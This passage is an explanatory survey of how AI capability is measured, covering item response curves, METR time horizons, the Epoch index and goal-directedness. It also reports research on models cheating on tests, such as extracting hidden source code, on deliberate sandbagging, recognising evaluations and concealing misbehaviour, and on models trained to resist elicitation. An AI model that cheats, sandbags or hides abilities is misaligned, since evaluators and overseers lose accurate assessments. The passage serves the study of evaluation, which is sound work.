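With one right option and one wrong one, the Boltzmann rule turns into the item response formula. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator gives

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{\beta v_r}}{e^{\beta v_r} + e^{\beta v_w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (v_r - v_w)}} = \sigma(\beta (v_r - v_w))$$

where v_r and v_w are the values of the right and wrong options. Put a in place of β and θ − b in place of the difference in value, and the two are identical. The slope plays the part of choice precision, while ability minus difficulty plays the part of how much better the right answer is than the wrong one. With three equally bad wrong answers instead of one, the result is σ(β(v_r − v_w) − ln 3), which is the same curve moved sideways. That is why a choice precision of 1.3 gave a score of 55% on the four-option test.

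The Boltzmann and item response formulas match, so a shallow curve is compatible with two explanations. In the Boltzmann explanation, the model has worked out what each option is worth but chooses carelessly. In the usual item response explanation, a weaker model distinguishes less clearly between the options in the first place.

Cognitive diagnostic models, used in educational testing, distinguish these failures. As Jo and Wilson describe them, someone who has the necessary skills still fails with a slip probability s, and someone who lacks them succeeds with a guess probability g. In the guessing account of the score of 55, s = 0 and g = 0.25, while in the Boltzmann account the language model has every skill and s = 0.45.

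### Testing one model at a time

Suppose a model gets 73% of a set of equally hard questions right. Its log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), are about 1, so a(θ − b) ≈ 1. A slope a of 1 with an ability θ one unit above the difficulty b would produce this score, as would a slope of 0.5 with an ability two units above it.

Using questions of different difficulty helps estimate ability only if we know how far apart the difficulties are. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easier set and 73% on a harder one, so its log-odds fall from 2 to 1. If the difficulties are 0 and 1, the slope is 1 and the ability is 2. If they are 0 and 2, the slope is 0.5 and the ability is 4. Choice precision has the same scale problem. Results from other models can show which questions are harder, but the scale's unit and zero point are still conventions.

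The problem grows when researchers estimate several abilities at once. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) wanted to profile each system's strengths. They started with 18 capabilities, including working memory and planning, and had two language models rate from 0 to 5 how much of each capability a benchmark question demands. They dropped two capabilities because the raters disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded related ones too. The finished set contained 19,535 questions.

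In their model, each capability has a margin, which is the system's level minus the level that the question demands. The margins combine into one number, with the smallest counting most, and an intercept α shifts the total:

$$\text{log-odds of success} = \alpha + \text{combined margin}$$

If the combined margin is 1.5 and α is 0, the chance of success is 82%. If every capability were 1 higher and α were −1, the chance would still be 82%. The answers therefore show which capabilities are high relative to the others, but not how high they are overall. Prunty and colleagues also set the slope to 1, because they couldn't separate it from the scale of the capabilities using a single system's answers.

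To see how much this matters, they simulated twenty systems with known profiles and tried to recover the profiles from simulated answers. They fitted the intercept once separately for each system and once as a single value shared by all twenty.

| What they tried to recover | Separate intercepts | One shared intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the profile (correlation with the truth) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
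| Overall level (correlation with the truth) | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Which of two systems suits a job better (share correct, chance is 50%) | 53% | 90% |

Without an anchor, comparing two systems for a job was barely better than chance. But the simulated systems did share one intercept, and the same equations were used to generate and interpret the answers, so the correlation of 0.98 shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. With real systems, using the anchor means assuming that systems with equal capabilities are equally successful. If one system gives up early or gets a badly suited prompt, the shared intercept makes its estimated capability too low.

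### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, bases its measure of ability on how long tasks take people. For the first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

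For each model, METR fits the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\ln h - \ln t))$$

where t is the length of the task. This is the item response formula with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability. When t equals h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. As Kwa and colleagues point out, ordinary item response models learn difficulties from the test-takers' own results, whereas here they come from human working time. That outside scale makes it possible to estimate both a slope and an ability for a single model.

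METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and the two horizons together reveal the slope. A chance of 80% means log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, so

$$a = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(h_{50} / h_{80})}$$

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, which is 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41 in log-odds per doubling of task length (or a = 0.58, since the formula uses natural logarithms). The curve then implies the following:

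| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested in 2025, the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The decline looked this gradual partly because METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep slopes. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

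The fitted slope mixes the randomness of repeated attempts with variation between tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for the model. A shallow slope is therefore not enough to show low choice precision, where the model's success on a given task is close to a coin toss. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at one task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time, so much of the apparent noise is variation between tasks.

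Failures on easy tasks also distort the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fit has to flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR (2026) refitted the results of Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

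The 80% figure is less reliable in principle because the same two parameters have to fit both ends of the curve. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. A Bayesian item response analysis of the same data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It also finds that four different growth curves fit the past data about equally well but diverge strongly afterwards.

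Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR is more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's value, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's result. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

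During 2026 the best models reached the limit of what the suite could measure. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, but had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The other lengths are estimates, and in METR's March analysis one in five such estimates was off by more than a factor of four. Correcting for noise in the lengths would lower Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by perhaps 25% to 40%, though METR considers this very uncertain. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

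When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks, including a constrained race to train a small language model and a test of conceptual argument.

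Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR staff thought that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Scoring such tasks depends on human opinion, so adding more of them makes the results less clear than pass-or-fail marking does.

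### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different route to a single number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from dozens of existing benchmarks. No model has taken all of them, and a score of 60% means different things on different ones, so averaging the percentages would be useless. Epoch instead fits an item response curve with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

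$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } k = \sigma(a_k(C_m - D_k))$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The fitting procedure searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose both slopes are 1 and model A scores 73% on the first benchmark and 27% on the second. Its log-odds are 1 and −1, so the second benchmark is two units harder. Model B took only the second benchmark and scored 73%. Its log-odds there are two units higher than A's, so B is two units more capable, and the formula predicts a score of about 95% on the first. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

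The index estimates a slope for each benchmark, whereas METR estimates one for each model, so the index has no separate parameter for a model's unreliability. If two models know the same amount but one makes more careless mistakes, the index rates that one as less capable.

A single index value also hides what a model is good at. Suppose two benchmarks have equal difficulty and slope, and one model scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second, while another scores 50% and 88%. Both models get the same index value, and the formula predicts about 69% for each model on each benchmark, which is wrong in all four cases. Real models are less lopsided than this. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, and the six systems that Prunty and colleagues studied had ability profiles with very similar shapes. Even so, Prunty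 and colleagues' estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were fairly close overall (3.70 and 3.38) but far apart on planning (4.25 and 2.37).

Measuring the speed of progress with this scale requires care. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, discusses a METR study that estimates recent progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison uses ECI scores and assumes that a point gained today is worth as much as a point gained in 2024. On a given benchmark, each point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but this is a property of the chosen curve and doesn't guarantee that equal steps on the index require equal research effort or are equally useful. The estimate also depends on which models are included, since adding Anthropic's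 recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### Predicting results on new tasks

An ability estimate is useful if it predicts what a model will do on tasks nobody has tried. METR's March analysis tested this within its own suite by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curve and predicting the model's results on the missing family. The predictions were best when every model was given the same slope. With about 230 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

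This result implies that once all models share a slope and take the same tasks, a model's horizon depends on its results only through its weighted average success rate. *how to game the metr plot* similarly argues that the horizon may add little to average accuracy, and notes that METR's data contained only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. The human times do add a unit that people can interpret and a way to compare tasks from different sources.

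A model's time horizon depends on whose time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave models real software problems from METR's own code, which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix as the code's maintainers did. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted but fell short of what the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon is therefore better evidence of whether a model can replace a newcomer than of whether it can replace someone who knows the project.

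Predictions fail more badly across subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. On a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success, although higher-priced jobs should take longer. METR has no explanation for this result.

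Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work, and that the length of tasks they could complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against applying METR's figures to ordinary work. It doesn't show that METR's curves are wrong for its own tasks, which are self-contained and automatically marked, unlike messy internal projects.

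Capability profiles are meant to do better here, because they describe a new task by its demands. Prunty and colleagues compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres. We can predict from this that the athlete would fail at three metres, but we couldn't if we only knew that they had cleared 85% of their attempts. The study's questions provide little evidence about the hardest work, though, because none reached the top demand level and only a few reached the one below. The levels are also defined separately for each capability, so a low estimate for reasoning about objects and a high one for factual memory may partly reflect where the rating scales were set.

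Evidence on unseen tasks is limited so far. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks from rated demands, but mainly to test whether including propensities improved the predictions. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which capabilities their work required and combined the replies with the profiles of six AI systems, but did not check the resulting scores against the systems' performance in those jobs. Because the employees rated how important each capability was rather than how much of it a task demanded, the scores can help in choosing which tasks to try first but can't be used to estimate a system's chance of completing them.

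## When a model scores low, is it unable or pursuing something else?

Time horizons and capability indexes measure a model's ability only if it was trying to score well. Without that assumption, a high score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. If a model reliably solves hard equations without guessing or finding the answers somewhere, it can solve them, whatever its objective. A model that fails to solve them may be unable to, or it may have stopped early or pursued a different goal.

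Suppose a model makes a real attempt at a share e of the questions, chosen without regard to difficulty. It solves a share c of those and earns nothing on the rest. Its score s is then e × c, so

$$s \;\le\; c = \frac{s}{e} \;\le\; \frac{s}{e_{\min}}$$

where e_min is the lowest effort that the evaluator thinks possible. A score of 40% fits a model that tried everything and could do 40% of it, and also a model that tried 40% and could do all of it. The score is therefore a lower bound on ability. If the evaluator has grounds to believe that the model tried at least 80% of the questions, ability can be at most 50%, but those grounds have to come from somewhere other than the score.

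Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, similarly distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do well. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the skill itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of French vocabulary. One reasonable prompt that works proves possession, but proving absence would mean ruling out all the untried ones.

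### Measuring effort against the model's own ability

One way to estimate effort is to compare a model's result with the result its skills should have produced. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{skill}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

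Each V is the average number of points a policy earns on the task. V_actual is the average for the model's own policy, and V_random is the average for a policy that acts at random. V_skill is the highest average achievable with the model's level of skill.

Suppose random actions would earn 20 points, the model's skills should earn it 80, and it earns 50. Its goal-directedness is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5. If a weaker model also earns 50, but its skills should earn it only 50, its goal-directedness is 1. A negative value means that the model did worse than chance, and a value above 1 means that the evaluator underestimated its skills.

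The predicted score of 80 has to be estimated because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues built tasks out of smaller ones, tested each model on the smaller ones separately, and simulated how well it would do on the combined task if it performed each part equally well there. In every task, the model handled three to five toy blocks by typing commands.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
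|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite disruptions | The previous three, and building a given arrangement |
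| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All five |

In the tasks with unknown heights, the model could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm, so a model that measures repeatedly can choose much better. The disruptions in the building tasks were a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's own and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear.

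For information gathering, the prediction works like this:

1. Ask the model to estimate a single block's height, with no other task, and record its errors over many runs.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks in one run of the main task and add a randomly drawn error to each.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

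Suppose the true heights are 9, 8 and 7 cm and the errors drawn are −0.4, −0.2 and +1.1 cm. The simulated model then measures the blocks as 8.6, 7.8 and 8.1 cm tall, so it stacks the first and third. The tower is 16 cm tall, when 17 cm was possible. The prediction therefore accounts for the errors a model makes when it is asked only to measure.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since replaced by newer ones. Three were Gemini models, three were GPT models and two were Claude models. Each attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task were small enough to be due to chance. Both scored very high on plan and execute despite making mistakes, because they made about as many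 mistakes when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was the whole task but did no better than the others at planning and building together, so their goal-directedness was lower.

The clearest failure was that every model took fewer readings per block when the measurements were part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so, and its towers were worse than they could have been.

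The longer conversation might explain this, since models often do worse with more text in front of them. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the original. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes didn't. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but its score stayed well below the predicted one. Telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made its towers worse.

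The models ranked similarly across the four tasks and on a different kind of test, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly stable trait, although tasks with toy blocks are narrow evidence for this.

The measure is suited to finding models that try less as the work gets longer, because it depends on the model trying harder on the subtasks than on the whole task. It would miss a model that consistently concealed a skill. If a model could score 80 on the whole task but did badly enough on the subtasks to lower its predicted score to 50, a result of 50 would give it a goal-directedness of 1, which indicates full commitment. The predicted score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model could score.

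The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model with those aims might have good reason to measure each block only once. A value of 0.5 could mean that the model is making a partial effort to build the tallest tower, or that it is fully committed to building a reasonable tower in a few steps. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people, who also balance an assigned goal against background aims such as saving energy.

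### Wrong moves and wrong maps

A model can also fail because it has misunderstood its situation, even if it is fully pursuing the goal. Someone who walks confidently in the wrong direction may not care about arriving, or may have a bad map. To separate these explanations, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the moves and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published.

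The model had to move through square grids to a goal, one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes, and the model received the whole grid as text. A move counted as optimal if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. On the smallest grids, 97% of moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, with optimal moves falling from 100% in open rooms to 67% in mazes.

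Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, swapped rows with columns, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changed the difficulty. If the model had relied on a habit such as tending to move right, its results should have been worse on the changed grids, but the researchers found no significant difference on any measure.

A second set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but its moves are also compatible with a weak second goal of collecting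 keys.

Arghal and colleagues examined how the model represented the grid by training a probe, a small separate network that predicts what each square contains from the model's internal activations. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. With a decoded map for each step, they could check whether a move that was wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one.

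On average, 58% of the suboptimal moves were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 88% on grids with few walls to 37% in mazes. The moves alone could not have shown this, because a step away from the goal looks the same whether the model has the goal's location wrong or has stopped pursuing it. If the decoded maps accurately reflect the model's internal representation of the grid, more than half of the moves that looked like a lack of effort were due to mistakes about the layout.

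The 58% warrants caution because two different moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would be optimal on even an arbitrary wrong map. The model's moves also fit the real grid better overall. Averaged across grid sizes, 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded grid's figure above 87%, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

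It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe decodes to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect.

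### Three time horizons from the same attempts

Low effort and wrong beliefs make a model score below its ability. A model can also score high without doing the work, which is why METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR (2026) ran the model on its usual suite of software tasks. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had run in the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways, each of which gives a different 50% horizon:

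| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the last figure is more than twenty times the first. The Transformer news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. For scale, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, and the upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

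To see what each treatment assumes, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of similar length. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four.

| Treatment | Success rate | Assumed honest successes among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10, or 30% | 0 |
| Discard | 3 of 6, or 50% | 2 |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% | 4 |

The evaluator wants to know how many of the four tasks the model could have completed honestly, and the answer depends on why it cheated.

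METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants to know how often the model will do a job as instructed. Using the result to estimate ability assumes that the model's objective was to solve the task properly and that it cheated only when it couldn't. If its objective was simply to pass, it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved because cheating was easier, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low.

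Counting cheating as success treats passing as the objective, so the resulting figure measures how well the model can pass by any available means. Finding a flaw in a test takes skill, but a different skill from spending a week building software. The figure measures the ability to build software only if the model could have honestly completed every task it cheated on.

Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated gives a fair estimate of its capability only if, among tasks of the same length, the model was no more likely to cheat on those it would otherwise have failed. If the model cheats when it is stuck, this condition fails and the remaining attempts overstate its capability. The condition might hold for a model that cheats whenever it notices an opportunity.

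METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The 270-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the range that the suite can measure. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how many cheating attempts METR detected, since any it missed counted as successes. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, in which case the horizon could change without any change in ability.

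METR still reached a conclusion, using results on other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in capabilities. It believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research, so it did not expect the model to fully automate AI research. In Bayesian terms, this conclusion depended largely on the prior, because the test results were compatible with horizons that would have justified very different decisions. METR also discloses that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, but says that OpenAI's review did not change any.

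### Deliberate underperformance and recognising a test

A model that sandbags scores below what it can do, which is the opposite effect to cheating. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that sandbagging could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions. The institute evaluated ten methods of detecting it.

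Most experiments use models that researchers have instructed or trained to underperform, so the researchers know there is a hidden ability and can check whether a method finds it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from what a model has learned to pursue. OpenAI's o3 came closer to model-initiated sandbagging when it failed the chemistry test on purpose, although the testers had planted the note that gave it a reason to fail.

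A model that recognises a test has a reason to underperform only if a low score would serve one of its objectives. But recognising the test allows it to behave differently there than in use, so its effort on the test becomes weak evidence of its effort elsewhere. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained a small model to behave this way by rewarding wrong answers whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation. It answered 85% of school science questions correctly when the prompt gave no such indication and 4% when it did. The prompts in the final test indicated an evaluation in wording that had not appeared in training, so the model seems to have learned the general idea of an evaluation.

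A model that scores 4% on 100 questions with four options each must have some way of telling which answers are right. A model that knew nothing and guessed would get about 25 right, and its chance of getting 4 or fewer is below one in ten million. A model that deliberately got 25 right, or that deliberately performed like a weaker but honest model, could not be detected this way.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR also saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these tendencies were so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed worse ones. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer of them, since a clean record would be likely whether that model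 had better aims or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that telling these two cases apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

### Bringing out hidden ability

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators can change the prompt, for example by adding solved examples, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of correct answers. Fine-tuning may work even if no known prompt does, because it directly changes how the model responds.

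These methods are hard to judge because nobody normally knows how much ability a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by training password-locked models, which answer well when the prompt contains the password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password shows how much ability the model has, so a method can be judged by how much of that ability it recovers without the password.

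Fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Poor demonstrations were less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model usually ended up better than the weaker one but well short of its own ability.

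Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the good ones, recovered most of the hidden skill at programming. It did much worse on mathematics when the model was imitating one that almost never solved a problem, because there were hardly any correct answers to reinforce. An evaluator would have the same difficulty with a model that never showed the skill.

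Le and colleagues reported even stronger results in August 2026, after locking eleven models of different sizes. On average, fine-tuning closed between 90% and 103% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with its password. Their own method closed 94% to 101% of the gap without further training. It records a model's internal activity while the model answers honestly, then sets a few directions in that activity to the recorded values when the model is underperforming.

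In November, Niyigaba and colleagues got more mixed results. They told four models to underperform on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and tried several ways to get the right answers anyway. One was to write the opening words of the model's response. They also developed a form of training that adjusts only certain attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text. It selects the heads whose links to related heads weakened most when the model was underperforming.

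| Model | No elicitation | Opening words supplied | Five solved examples | Fine-tuning | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 31% | 16% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 68% | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 42% | 51% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 28% | 20% | 74% | 77% |

The fine-tuning column reports results for LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. LoRA beat both prompting methods on three of the four models, but both prompting methods did better on Qwen3-32B. Solved examples lowered Mistral-24B's score. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could easily have concluded that a model lacked knowledge that another method would have revealed.

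On two password-locked Mistral models, prompting with five solved examples raised accuracy to 58% and 51%, while full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18%. This seems to conflict with the near-complete recovery that Greenblatt and colleagues and Le and colleagues report. The training data may explain the discrepancy. Niyigaba and colleagues used a few demonstrations from MMLU, whereas the locks concern hazardous knowledge, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on subjects outside the lock was not very effective. If so, fine-tuning is reliable mainly when the evaluator has correct answers in the relevant subject, which may be scarce for tasks that human experts can't do.

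### When elicitation fails

Le and colleagues also tested a locked model that had been further trained to resist elicitation. No method they tried on it, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within four percentage points of the original model's, and removing the extra training restored the ordinary lock. An evaluator without the password would have seen a model that scored badly and barely improved under methods that had worked on eleven others.

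How much a failure should lower the estimate of a model's ability depends on how often the method works when there is something to find. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous skill. A method that exposes 95% of hidden skills finds nothing. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9} \approx 0.6\%$$

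If the method exposes only 10% of hidden skills, the same failure leaves the chance at about 9%, almost where it started.

Successful elicitation is stronger evidence, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model was sandbagging. An honest model may also improve when it sees worked examples or learns the expected format, and long training can teach it a new skill. A large gain is hard to explain as new learning if it came from one demonstration rather than thousands. Whether the skill was hidden or newly taught may not matter much for a safety decision if anyone who obtains the model could carry out the same training.

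In practice, evaluators don't know the 95% figure used in the example. They can estimate it by locking copies of a model and counting how often a method unlocks them, but the estimate applies only to abilities hidden in a similar way. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural concealment may depend on context in more complicated ways than password-locking does. Le and colleagues found that even artificial kinds of concealment differ from each other. When they applied internal directions from models told to underperform to password-locked models, they recovered almost none of the hidden ability.

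## Can a model's objective be recovered from its outputs?

Researchers have tested elicitation methods by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether each method could find it. They can test methods for inferring objectives in the same way, by training a model on a known reward function and then trying to infer that function from the model's outputs. Nobody knows the true objective of a model in ordinary use, so researchers have to judge an inferred objective by how well it predicts other behaviour. In both cases they must assume a decision rule linking the objective to the outputs, because without one any reward function fits any behaviour.

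### Recovering a known reward with the maximum-margin method

Developers train most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is a convenient target for inverse reinforcement learning because it is a reward function known to have shaped the language model's behaviour.

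An early attempt came from Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then tried to reconstruct the reward with the maximum-margin method, which in its general form works like this:

1. Describe each text by a list of numbers, its features. Joselowitz and colleagues used the language model's internal activations.
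2. Average the features over the trained model's outputs, and separately over the outputs of some alternative model.
3. Find the weights that put the two averages as far apart as possible, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. The weighted sum of a text's features is the inferred reward.
4. Generate outputs that do well under the inferred reward, add them to the alternatives, and repeat until the trained model's outputs no longer score noticeably higher.

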